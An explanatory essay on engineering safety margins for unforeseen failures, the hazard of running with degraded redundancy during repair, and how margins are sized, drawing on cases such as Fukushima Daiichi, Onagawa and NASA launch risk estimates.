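# Safety margins for unforeseen failures and the risk of running degraded during repair

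## Safeguards, margins, redundancy and repair: the basic ideas

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a failure or limit the harm it does, such as a boiler's relief valve or a hospital's backup generator. Engineers usually choose safeguards by listing the ways a system could fail, judging how likely and how harmful each would be, and protecting against the ones that matter. Some failures never get onto the list, and the safeguards chosen from it may not protect against them. Safeguards also break, and the system then often keeps running for hours or weeks with part of its protection missing while someone repairs the safeguard.

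A simple example shows both worries. A heated vessel in a chemical plant will burst if its pressure climbs too high. The plant has two identical protection channels, each with its own pressure sensor and its own switch in the heater's power supply. When a sensor reads above a limit, its switch opens and the heater stops. One open switch is enough, so the plant could manage with a single channel. It has two because either may be broken when it is needed.

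### Failure modes, design basis and margin

The nuclear safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is also useful outside nuclear power, defines a failure as the loss of an item's ability to function within its acceptance criteria. A channel on the vessel therefore fails when it becomes unable to stop the heater, whether or not the pressure is high. If nobody tests the channel, the failure may stay hidden until the pressure rises. Engineers call a hidden failure like this a latent fault.

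A failure mode is a particular way that something can fail. The sensor can stick at a normal reading, or the switch can weld itself shut. The channel can also cut the heater for no reason, which loses the plant some production but hurts nobody. It is often easier to foresee that a part will fail than how it will fail. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes a Boeing 777 that pitched upwards on its own after leaving Perth in 2005. An accelerometer had failed, and the aircraft carried a backup. But the designers had assumed that a broken accelerometer would always put out zero volts, and this one put out a high voltage, which the flight computer misinterpreted.

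The list of foreseen troubles is formally called the design basis. The IAEA defines it as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. The *Design-basis accident* entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary defines an accident on such a list as a postulated accident that the plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. The vessel's design basis might include a jammed heater control, a blocked outlet and the loss of either channel.

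Margin is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. The computer scientist John Regehr gives the usual formula in *Margin in Software Systems*. If the largest expected load is L, and the system still works under a load of (1 + S) × L, its margin of safety is S. The structural parts of buildings typically have a margin of 100%, so they can bear twice the expected maximum. Pressure vessels have 250% to 300%, and aircraft landing gear may have only 25%.

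Engineers can also state a margin in terms of risk. Suppose an agency sets a ceiling on the probability that a spacecraft loses its crew. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett propose subtracting an allowance for everything the risk calculation misses, and requiring the calculated risk from known causes to fit under what is left. They point out that space programmes routinely require reserves of cost, mass and thrust, but have traditionally required none on the calculated probability of disaster.

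### Redundancy and defence in depth

Redundancy means having more components or safeguards than a function needs, so that the function survives the loss of some. The vessel's second channel is an example. Downer distinguishes redundant parts that share the work all the time, like an airliner's engines, from those that sit idle until they are needed, like a backup generator. Both of the vessel's channels monitor the pressure continuously, but their switches sit idle for months and can corrode in that time.

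Defence in depth is broader than redundancy, though people often confuse the two. Redundancy duplicates one job, while defence in depth combines layers that do different jobs, each dealing with the failure of the layer before it. The IAEA counts five levels for a nuclear plant, and they apply fairly well to the vessel. Good construction and a reliable heater control keep the pressure normal. An alarm lets an operator correct a drift. The two channels stop the heater if the drift continues. A blast wall limits the damage if the vessel still bursts, and an evacuation plan protects the neighbours. According to the NRC's *Defense in depth* entry, the aim is not to rely solely on any single layer, however robust.

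One reason for the layers is ignorance. The NRC (2016) told the public that they compensate for a lack of knowledge, since even an event it has anticipated may have unpredictable characteristics and effects. Margin also compensates for lack of knowledge, and redundancy is one form of margin. Regehr lists replication among the ways to give a computer system margin against hardware defects. The vessel needs one working channel and has two, so its margin is 100% until one channel fails and zero afterwards.

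A steel beam that is strong enough to carry a heavy load has its spare strength again once the load comes off, but the vessel gets its spare channel back only when somebody repairs it.

### The three states of a two-channel system

Two quantities describe how often the vessel loses a protection channel and how long the loss lasts. The failure rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures per working channel per unit of time. If a channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours of service, λ is 1/10,000 per hour. The repair time, τ (tau), is the average length of the repair period, which runs from the loss of a channel until somebody has restored and checked it. During this period the plant is in degraded operation, meaning it keeps running with part of its protection missing.

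In their textbook slides *Continuous Time Markov Chain*, Trivedi and Bobbio (2017) label the states of such a system by the number of components still working.

| State | Channels working | If the pressure climbs too high | Ways out of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | The heater stops, even if one channel fails at that moment | Either channel fails: to state 1, at rate 2λ |
| 1 | One | The heater stops only if the remaining channel works | That channel fails: to state 0, at rate λ. Or repair succeeds: back to state 2 |
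| 0 | None | Nothing stops the heater | Repair of either channel: back to state 1 |

The first row has 2λ because two channels are running and either can break. With the figure above, a first failure should occur about every 5,000 hours, compared with every 10,000 in a plant with a single channel. Adding a channel makes the loss of all protection rarer, but it also makes degraded operation more common.

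The system leaves state 1 when either the working component fails or the broken one is repaired, as the software company PTC also describes in a manual on reliability modelling. The safety of the repair period depends almost entirely on which happens first. On the vessel, state 0 is not yet an accident, because the vessel bursts only if the pressure climbs before a repair. A rocket in flight needs its guidance at every moment, so it has no time for a repair. Downer recounts that in 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance computers within milliseconds of each other, veered off course and broke up.

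The table assumes that the crew knows which state the plant is in, but often nobody does. MathPages' *Markov Modeling for Reliability* describes a system of two units. The operator monitors one continuously and repairs it within 100 hours of a failure, but inspects the other only every 1,000 hours. If the second unit breaks just after an inspection, the system can run for nearly 1,000 hours in state 1 while its operator believes it is in state 2. Downer gives a real example, the rudder control of the Boeing 737, which the US aviation regulator criticised in 1995. The control had a main slide and a spare. The spare did so little in normal flight that it could fail without anyone noticing, and the aircraft would then fly for long periods one failure away from disaster.

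Engineers work from diagrams like this because nobody can run a computer for long enough to observe a failure probability of one in ten million per mission, as Butler and Johnson (1995) explain in *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, a NASA tutorial. Instead, the analyst draws the states, estimates the rates of moving between them, and computes the probability of failure. The analyst assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there. The diagram also leaves out a direct move from state 2 to state 0, which a common-cause failure (one cause taking out both channels) would produce. Butler and Johnson acknowledge that building a model is at best an art and that the result depends strongly on the model.

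### Unknown and underappreciated failures

Failures that surprise designers are either unknown, meaning nobody had thought of them, or underappreciated, meaning people knew about them but judged them too unlikely or too mild to matter.

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, one after another, within minutes. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud, and landed in Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple engine failure so improbable that it taught pilots to interpret the signs of one as an instrument fault. This was an unknown failure, because nobody had considered ash.

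Benjamin and colleagues class the dangers behind both Space Shuttle disasters as underappreciated. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold. Before Columbia was lost in 2003, it knew that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. It underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier successes had made it overconfident and nobody had properly validated the models, including those predicting foam damage to the wing's leading edge. Each booster joint had a second O-ring behind the first, and Downer, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reports that this redundancy reassured NASA about a part it had long known to be troublesome.

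The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart, even in hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues count the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 as a known risk that happened to occur, but they concede that some would call it underappreciated and that a single accident of its type cannot show which view is right. The distinction still matters when judging a safeguard, because a reviewer can question the low probability recorded for an underappreciated failure. An unknown failure has no recorded estimate to check, so protection against it has to come from margin, from safeguards that work whatever the cause, or from a wider search.

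### Two claims about margin and repair

One claim to test is that protection designed for foreseen failures leaves too little margin for unforeseen ones. Two programs that Regehr mentions illustrate the claim: CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and seL4, the core of an operating system. Both have mathematical proofs of correctness, but neither has any margin against a flaw outside the proof, such as a bug in the separate tool that loads the program into memory.

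In a 2002 talk, *A New Focus for a New Century*, the computer scientist David Patterson suggested that computing might never become dependable until it adopted civil engineering's margin of safety, or "margin of ignorance", to cover what engineers don't or can't know. Vendors were advertising systems that worked 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Customers were getting 99% to 99.9%, or about nine hours to three and a half days of downtime. Patterson wanted an end to the excuse that some failures don't count, and proposed over-engineering by one or two nines, a tenfold or hundredfold cut in downtime. On those figures the proposal looks modest, because the shortfall was two to three nines. Even a margin of two nines would have closed only the smallest gap.

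However, protection designed for one failure sometimes covers others. After Columbia, NASA began to photograph the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and Benjamin and colleagues note that the same inspection also protected against damage from micrometeoroids and debris. A measure aimed narrowly at one scenario has no such side benefit. The vessel's channels fall in between. They stop the heater on high pressure whatever caused it to malfunction, including causes nobody listed, but they do nothing if the pressure comes from a chemical reaction that needs no heater. The margin a list-based design leaves therefore depends on how its safeguards work and has to be checked case by case.

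The other claim is that engineers can predict the hazard of the repair period, and can calculate and limit it in advance, even though many failures come as a surprise. They do not need to know why a channel will break to know that one eventually will, that one channel will then remain, and that the repair will take time. A worn sensor, a flooded cabinet and a technician's mistake all put the vessel in state 1. Butler and Johnson similarly note that their models need to include only the large fault-related events and can ignore most of what goes on inside the machine.

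The plant's operators can foresee the degraded state, however, but not always how long it will last or how dangerous it will be. The 747 over the Indian Ocean also passed through a period of degraded operation, with three engines, then two, then one. That period lasted minutes because whatever had stopped the first engine was also stopping the others, so the assumption that history does not matter did not hold. An unfamiliar fault can also lengthen the repair, since the crew has to find out what broke before fixing it.

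Redundancy connects the two claims, because the spare channel is the margin and the first failure uses it up. Until the repair is complete, the system has no reserve against another failure, foreseen or not. If an engineer calculates λ by adding up the rates of the known ways a channel can fail, λ leaves out the unknown ones and is too low. The plant will then enter degraded operation more often than the engineer predicted, and each time the remaining channel will be less reliable than calculated. A failure rate measured over years of service is less affected, because it counts every breakdown that occurred, whether or not anyone had foreseen its cause.

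## Checking what a list of foreseen failures leaves unprotected

The list of failures behind a set of safeguards usually comes from two kinds of analysis. A failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system and traces the harm each can do, while a fault tree starts from the harm and traces it back to the parts. Someone must also choose the design basis, which is how severe an event the safeguards have to handle. Each of these steps can leave some failures out.

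### How engineers make the list

In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team records how each part of the system can fail, what would follow, how anyone would notice, and usually a score for severity and likelihood. For the heated vessel with its two protection channels, the sensor has one row for sticking at a normal reading and another for reading too high, and the switch has a row for welding shut. The team then works down from the worst scores, adding tests and spares until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

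A fault tree begins with one event that the team wants to prevent, such as the vessel bursting. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. The vessel bursts if the pressure climbs too high AND channel A fails to act AND channel B fails to act. Channel A fails to act if its sensor sticks OR its switch welds shut. If the pressure climbs too high once a year, and each channel fails on one such occasion in 100, the tree gives an estimate of one burst in 10,000 years.

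The design basis needs a limit on the size of floods, storms and earthquakes, because everyone knows they happen but not how large they can get. The Fukushima Daiichi Accident, the IAEA's 2015 report on the disaster, describes how nuclear designers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly set the limit for earthquakes. They took the largest earthquake on record in the region, made it larger to allow for the shortness of the record, and assumed it would strike at the closest point to the site.

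### What the methods miss

Checking parts one at a time tends to miss failures that can happen when no part is broken. Suppose the vessel's heater control reheats quickly after any interruption, and an oversensitive channel interrupts it several times a day. Each device works as designed, but the repeated heating and cooling may eventually crack the vessel wall. The team could fill in every row of its table correctly and still miss this problem.

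A fault tree covers only combinations of causes that somebody has put into it. The figure of 10,000 years also assumes that the two channels fail independently. Suppose their cabinets stand side by side under a water pipe, and on one in every 1,000 occasions when the pressure climbs, a leak has already disabled both. The vessel then bursts about once in 900 years. Engineers have models for adding common-cause failures like this one to the tree, but somebody first has to suspect the pipe, and wiring diagrams don't show which parts are physically close together.

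Human actions are hard to fit into either method. A technician who bypasses both channels for a test and forgets to restore them removes the protection without breaking anything. The analyst can add this error to the fault tree, but has to guess how often it will happen. The IAEA found that the probabilistic studies of Fukushima Daiichi left out floods that start inside the plant and were optimistic about how well people would manage an accident.

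A list can also include the right failure but give it the wrong value, as when the Boeing 777's designers misjudged the voltage that a broken accelerometer would produce. A mistaken limit in a design basis does more damage, because the height of the walls, the position of the pumps and the emergency procedures may all depend on it. A reviewer who checks these against each other will find that they agree, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

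### Highly optimized tolerance

In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a more general reason for such gaps. Tuning a system to perform as well as possible under the disturbances its designers expect makes it fragile to those they don't expect. Carlson and Doyle called this highly optimized tolerance.

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) illustrates the idea with a toy forest, a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each holding a tree or nothing. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. When trees are placed at random, the yield rises with planting up to a point, then collapses because one fire can reach nearly every tree. A planner who knows where sparks usually fall can do much better.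 Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, always where the next tree raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. Firebreaks divided the resulting forest into patches, which were smaller where sparks were more common.

This forest has two weaknesses. One tree planted in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. If sparks begin to fall evenly over the whole grid, the large patches burn much more often than the planner allowed for. Neither change makes much difference to a random forest, although its fires are larger to begin with.

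Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reduce the planner's task to a budget. In a simplified form of their problem, failure i occurs pᵢ times a year, and the designers spend rᵢ units of protection on it. Each occurrence then causes a loss of 1/rᵢ, much as r evenly spaced firebreaks cut a strip of forest into pieces about 1/r as long. With R units to spend, the designers want to

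minimise Σ pᵢ/rᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢ = R.

At the best split, an extra sliver of protection must be worth the same wherever it goes, since otherwise the designers could gain by moving some. That value is pᵢ/rᵢ², so rᵢ has to be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. (The published loss formula also subtracts a constant, which does not change the split.)

If three listed failures occur 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 times a year, the best way to divide 14 units among them is in proportion to the square roots of those rates. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the failures get 8, 4 and 2 units, and the yearly loss is 0.64/8 + 0.16/4 + 0.04/2 = 0.14. The rarest failure does four times as much harm per occurrence as the most common one, but on these figures the designers are right to accept that because this split minimizes the total yearly loss.

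A fourth failure that nobody listed would have one unit of protection by default, so each occurrence would cause a loss of 1, about as much as the listed failures cause in seven years. The designers could instead have spread all 15 units evenly over the four failures, 3.75 units each. If the unlisted failure never occurs, the even split loses 0.224 a year, 60% more than the original allocation. It is the better choice if the unlisted failure occurs more than about 0.11 times a year, or roughly once in nine years.

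Once in nine years is rather often for a failure nobody thought of, so spreading the units evenly seems to give up a lot to protect against it. Moving a single unit from the most common failure to the unlisted one would give up less.

| Units on the three listed failures and the unlisted one | Yearly loss if the unlisted failure never occurs | If it occurs once in 20 years | If it occurs every 2 years |
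|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2 and 1 | 0.140 | 0.190 | 0.640 |
| 7, 4, 2 and 2 | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.401 |
| 3.75 each | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.357 |

Moving the one unit loses 0.011 a year, but is worthwhile if the unlisted failure occurs more than about once in 44 years. The even spread does better than moving one unit only if that failure occurs at least about once every three years. On these numbers, the designers should keep their list and reserve a little margin for failures not on it.

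### Objections to the theory

Carlson and Doyle's optimised forests also have fire sizes that follow a power law, so enormous fires are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, showed that this result depends on a planner who cares only about the average yield. They gave the planner a stronger dislike of very large losses and reran the model on a 128-by-128 grid. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate dislike and to 0.888 with a strong one, while fires that burned the whole forest disappeared.

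Newman and colleagues conjectured that the cautious forest would also cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and with changed spark patterns, since its largest patches are smaller. They did not test this, and they conceded that caution could sacrifice more performance in other models. Still, their result is difficult to square with the stronger version of the theory, presented in Carlson and Doyle's *Complexity and robustness* (2002), that elaborate structure and "robust yet fragile" behaviour are inevitably intertwined. If a planner can remove the worst disasters by giving up less than two points of yield, much of the fragility is a choice. Carlson and Doyle had noted in 2000 that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to avoid such disasters, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

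Other objections concern the power law itself. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle assumed three other power laws to derive one, when two would have been enough. The formula of Newman and colleagues also has large fires becoming rare with size much faster than they do in real forests, with an exponent of 3/2 where the data give 1/2. Manning and colleagues reply that the budget version, which suits sparse protection, gives the right exponent. A designer of safeguards does not need to settle this dispute, because the 8, 4, 2 split exposes the system to the fourth failure whatever the distribution of losses.

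A more serious limitation is that the evidence from real systems is mostly illustrative. Carlson and Doyle point to power grids, computer networks and highways, but they stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on three mathematical models of cell division and found that fragile mechanisms were among the targets in cancer drug trials. That is encouraging for the theory, but it doesn't help much in judging how fragile a chemical plant is.

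### A margin protects only in its own quantity

The table also does not specify what the spare unit of protection would consist of when nobody knows which failure it is for. Spare strength is the obvious candidate. A floor built for twice its expected load will hold a crowd, a safe or a metre of wet snow from a broken roof, even if nobody listed those loads in advance.

But spare strength only helps against added load. Corrosion removes steel and so reduces the margin itself. In resonance, small pushes in time with a structure's natural rhythm build up into large movements. The remedy is to absorb the motion or change the rhythm, and doubling the strength of a beam doesn't necessarily do either.

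The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 65 kilometres an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could have withstood a much harder push than that wind exerted. But its deck was shallow and flexible, and when it began to twist, it changed the airflow in a way that twisted it further. Textbooks often call this resonance, but engineers now usually call it flutter because the wind was steady and did not push in a rhythm. The replacement bridge has a deep, stiff truss that lets the wind through.

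### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had plenty of margin against shaking but too little against flooding. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 shook the reactor buildings of Units 1 to 5 much harder than their designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had notably damaged the safety equipment. Within an hour, the tsunami that followed had disabled most of that equipment.

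Tsunamis were on the designers' list. They set their limit at 3.1 metres above sea level, the height of the wave that reached the nearby port of Onahama after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. They had no records of tsunamis at the site itself and treated this as support for the figure. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had recently struck Chile and Alaska, in similar geological settings, but the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not assume that one could happen off its own coast. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2014), TEPCO also cut 25 metres off a 35-metre natural seawall in 1967, to save construction costs and make equipment easier to move, and put the reactor buildings at 10 metres.

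Later estimates were higher. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights, but its standard model assumed that no tsunami would start in the stretch of the Japan Trench off the plant. TEPCO calculated a height of 6.1 metres with this method in 2009 and raised some pump motors. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation with a government research body's model, which allowed for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in that stretch. The result was a wave of around 15 metres, high enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator decided that the question needed more study. That study was still under way in March 2011, and TEPCO had taken no interim precautions, nor had the regulator demanded any.

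At first, the response went as planned. The earthquake cut off the outside power supply, the three running reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started in all six units. The seawalls, built for 5.5 metres, held back a first wave of 4 to 5 metres, but a second wave of 14 to 15 metres arrived about ten minutes later.

The plant had 13 emergency generators. Ten were water-cooled, and the wave wrecked the seawater pumps that supplied their cooling water. The other three were air-cooled, which should have protected them against this loss. Two of them apparently came through the flood undamaged, but the basement that held their switchgear filled with water. Only the third, which stood higher up in a separate building at Unit 6, kept running.

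Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating current. They were designed to cope with that for up to eight hours on battery power. But the water also reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and the operators had no procedure for losing both supplies. They could no longer read the water level in the reactors of Units 1 and 2. At Unit 1 they had been stopping and restarting a cooling system, as the rules required, so that the reactor would not cool too fast, and they had just stopped it when the power failed. They did not try to restart it for about three hours, and then it did not work. They could not have foreseen this from a table of component failures, because the system was off as a result of people following the procedure.

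The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Unit 6's surviving generator later helped to power Unit 5. Units 5 and 6 both reached cold shutdown, with their temperature below 100°C, on 20 March.

An IAEA fact-finding mission concluded in 2011 that the Fukushima Daiichi plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. According to the agency's 2015 report, the layers of defence did not help because the flood struck the first three at once. The IAEA also blamed a widespread belief in Japan that a nuclear accident on this scale was unthinkable, which operators accepted and the regulator did not challenge. Japan had no rule requiring operators to reassess natural hazards during a plant's life. The Japanese parliament's inquiry was harsher. It found collusion between the government, the regulators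 and TEPCO, as DW reported in *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012), and called the direct causes foreseeable.

Benjamin and colleagues considered two labels for Fukushima, known and underappreciated. "Underappreciated" seems to fit better, because TEPCO had a calculation of almost exactly the right tsunami height and gave it too little weight. Flooding had also affected nuclear plants in France in 1999, in India in 2004 and in Japan in 2007, when it affected TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The 15-metre figure came from a trial calculation with a model that the profession had not yet agreed on, but TEPCO could have moved some switchgear out of a basement before that was settled.

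### Onagawa

The Onagawa nuclear plant, run by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the epicentre than any other. The Taipei Times (2012) reported that the tsunami was more than 13 metres high there too, and all three reactors still reached cold shutdown.

The designers of the Onagawa nuclear plant did not predict the 2011 tsunami any better than those of Fukushima Daiichi. An IAEA mission to Onagawa (2012) reports that they expected a tsunami of about 3 metres when they designed the first unit. They still put the site at 14.8 metres, because great tsunamis had struck the region in 869 and 1611 and nobody knew how high those had been. This gave a margin of about 390% above the expected wave height. The main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, at 10 metres, had a margin of about 220%, which is more than twice the usual margin in the strength of a building but was still not enough. A percentage margin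 that is ample for one hazard can be too small for another whose size is harder to estimate.

Onagawa is good evidence that designers who work from a list of foreseen failures can still leave enough margin for one that is worse than they expected. It is weaker evidence about failures missing from the list. Onagawa's designers had foreseen tsunamis, and they left margin because they didn't know how high one could be. High ground is a fairly general safeguard because it protects against high water from any cause, but it doesn't protect against a fire or a software fault.

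The plant also came closer to trouble than its record suggests. The earthquake and tsunami cut four of its five outside power lines. At Unit 2, water flooded one of the two trains of a cooling system needed to remove heat from the reactor, then spread to neighbouring rooms and threatened the second train. Leaking watertight doors made the flooding worse. They were designed to keep water out of the room, but the water was already inside. The IAEA team concluded that flooding could credibly disable several safeguards at once, even at a plant that stood high enough.

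After the accident, other countries carried out "stress tests" of their nuclear plants against extreme natural hazards, and added backup sources of power and water. A reviewer can also start from the loss instead of the hazard, by assuming that the basement has flooded for whatever reason and working out what still runs. At Fukushima Daiichi, this exercise would have identified the switchgear for the two air-cooled generators as a weak point, and at Onagawa it could have identified the doors. The reviewer does not need to forecast the height of a wave, but would need a separate estimate of how likely flooding is to decide how much to spend on keeping the basement dry.

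## Setting the size of the margin

Designers who keep a safety margin for unforeseen failures have to decide how large to make it. Engineers either multiply the largest load they expect by a fixed number and make the part strong enough for the result, or calculate the probability of a disaster and require it to be well below the allowed limit.

### Fixed factors of safety

Engineers call the fixed number a factor of safety. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) generally sets a minimum of 1.4 for metal structures, whether or not a crew is on board. A strut with a maximum expected load of 100 kilonewtons must therefore carry 140 without breaking, a margin of 40%. The factor is higher where strength is harder to predict. Joints in safety-critical composite structures need 2.0, glass parts on robotic spacecraft need 3.0, and untested, unpressurised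 glass needs 5.0.

These numbers came more from experience than from calculation. US law still requires a factor of 1.5 for airliners. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) traces that figure to the US Air Corps, which adopted it for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Aircraft with about that much spare strength were already flying safely. The 1.4 came from a study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane, whose engineers wanted to save weight.

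Zipay and colleagues say the factor is meant to cover only loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Spare strength is meant for events like the one in 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5g, before the captain regained control. In their view, the factor does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in the material or manufacturing errors, and it would save a badly made part only by luck.

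Muller and Schmid, two US Air Force engineers, viewed the factor more favorably, writing that it still covers many contingencies and that designers would still need one. Both views are compatible with the fact that a thicker strut carries more load, whatever causes the load. The two views differ on how much of that benefit a designer may count on in advance.

A rocket accident favours the strict view. On 28 June 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 taking cargo to the International Space Station broke up a little over two minutes into its flight, probably because a strut holding a helium bottle inside an oxygen tank had snapped. According to Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, the strut had a certified strength of 10,000 pounds and was carrying about 2,000, which gave it a nominal safety factor of five.

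SpaceX blamed the failure on defective metal. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) treats manufacturing damage and faulty installation as equally credible causes, and calls the choice of part a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting without adequate screening or testing, and had disregarded the manufacturer's advice to use a safety factor of four. It is unclear how that advice fits with a nominal factor of five, but neither factor is much of a guide to the strength of a part that may be defective.

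### Whether a probability should replace the factor

Critics of fixed safety factors object that a factor does not measure how likely a failure is. Loads and strength both vary, so the ratio between them varies too. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single value of the factor has engineering significance only as a marker of the centre of that spread, and that the probability of failure should replace the factor.

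A simplified calculation by Zipay and colleagues illustrates the objection. Suppose the loads on a part follow a bell curve centred on zero, and every part breaks at exactly 1.4 times the limit load, the largest load the designers planned for. If they set that limit at three standard deviations, the part breaks at 4.2 standard deviations, and about one load in 75,000 is that large. If they set it at two, the part breaks at 2.8, and about one load in 390 is that large. Both parts have a factor of 1.4, but the second is nearly 200 times as likely to break.

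Probabilistic design requires knowing the probability distribution of the loads. Few engineers have enough data to say how often a load 4.2 standard deviations from the average occurs, and the answer changes greatly if extremes are a little more common than a bell curve implies. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) accept that probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves. But they conclude that in most applications the uncertainties are too large for it to give an objective probability of failure, and that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006) had already described coping with such dangers as part of the purpose of safe design in *Safe Design*.

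In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell treat safety factors as rules for reaching decisions from incomplete data. They suggest that people use these rules partly because they are simple and partly because decisions often cannot wait. On this account, a part that meets its safety factor satisfies a sensible rule but is not necessarily safe.

Doorn and Hansson recommend using both safety factors and probabilistic analysis, and engineers have largely done so. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* describes a method that keeps the factors but sets their values by studying how loads and strengths vary. Since 2017, the Netherlands has defined its flood protection standards as maximum probabilities of flooding. *Reliability-based partial factors for flood defenses* (Jongejan, Diermanse and colleagues, 2020)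 reports that engineers may check a defence against these standards with a full probabilistic assessment or a simplified one.

Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that the probabilistic approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that present practice still relies on robustness and quality assurance as well. For structures, NASA considers its fixed safety factors adequate based on experience, and engineers who want to use probabilistic criteria instead need approval for each case.

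No single load represents the combined danger to a whole spacecraft from its engines, its software, its crew's mistakes and passing debris, so NASA has to add up probabilities instead. The size of the margin depends on how much risk the sum leaves out.

### NASA's estimate of the missing risk

A probabilistic risk assessment lists the sequences of events that could end in disaster, estimates the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities. Safie and Fuller recount that NASA came to use such methods extensively after the Challenger accident. In 2014 the agency's safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of its new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

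To measure that gap, Benjamin and colleagues compared the risk of complex systems early in their working lives with the part of that risk that a good analysis would have found at the time. Most of their data came from spaceflight, with some from nuclear power, aircraft, army equipment and studies of human error.

The Space Shuttle estimate builds on *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied NASA's end-of-programme risk model to the Shuttle as it stood at earlier flights. It estimated a 1 in 12 risk of losing the crew on the first flight. One of the study's authors then lowered two entries, for debris strikes during ascent and for catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, to the much smaller values that applied late in the programme. The edited total was meant to represent what a detailed analysis would have found if neither Challenger nor Columbia had been lost. The unedited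 risk was about 5 times the edited one just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, and about 3 times just before the 87th.

No comparable analysis existed for most other launchers, so Benjamin and colleagues looked at how often launchers failed in 19 families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among the 15 families with at least five flights, 21 of the first 75 flights (five per family) failed, or 28%. The average failure rate for all 19 families over all their flights up to 1999 was about 7%.

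Surprises account for only part of that fourfold difference, since known risks also fall as engineers improve a design. The two effects have been estimated separately for three rocket families, using the first ten failures of each to calculate its initial failure rate. The American Atlas had its first ten failures within 19 flights, and its initial risk was about 3 times what known causes explained. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about 1 for the American Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable, so most of the surprises had already occurred with Thor.

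The authors counted three nuclear power accidents with core melting, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in 15,080 reactor-years of operation up to 2012, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study*, a US government analysis from 1975, had predicted one per 20,000. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate is 4, and it would have been 10 after the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents.

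The other evidence is looser. Early failure rates were 12 times the mature rates for some hydro-mechanical devices and 6 times for some army equipment. The authors assumed that better technology explained a factor of two in each case, which left ratios of 6 and 3.

### Turning the estimate into a limit

The margin ratio expresses the allowance as the risk missing from the analysis divided by the calculated risk. If the true risk is five times the calculated one, the missing risk is four times the calculated risk, so the margin ratio is 4.

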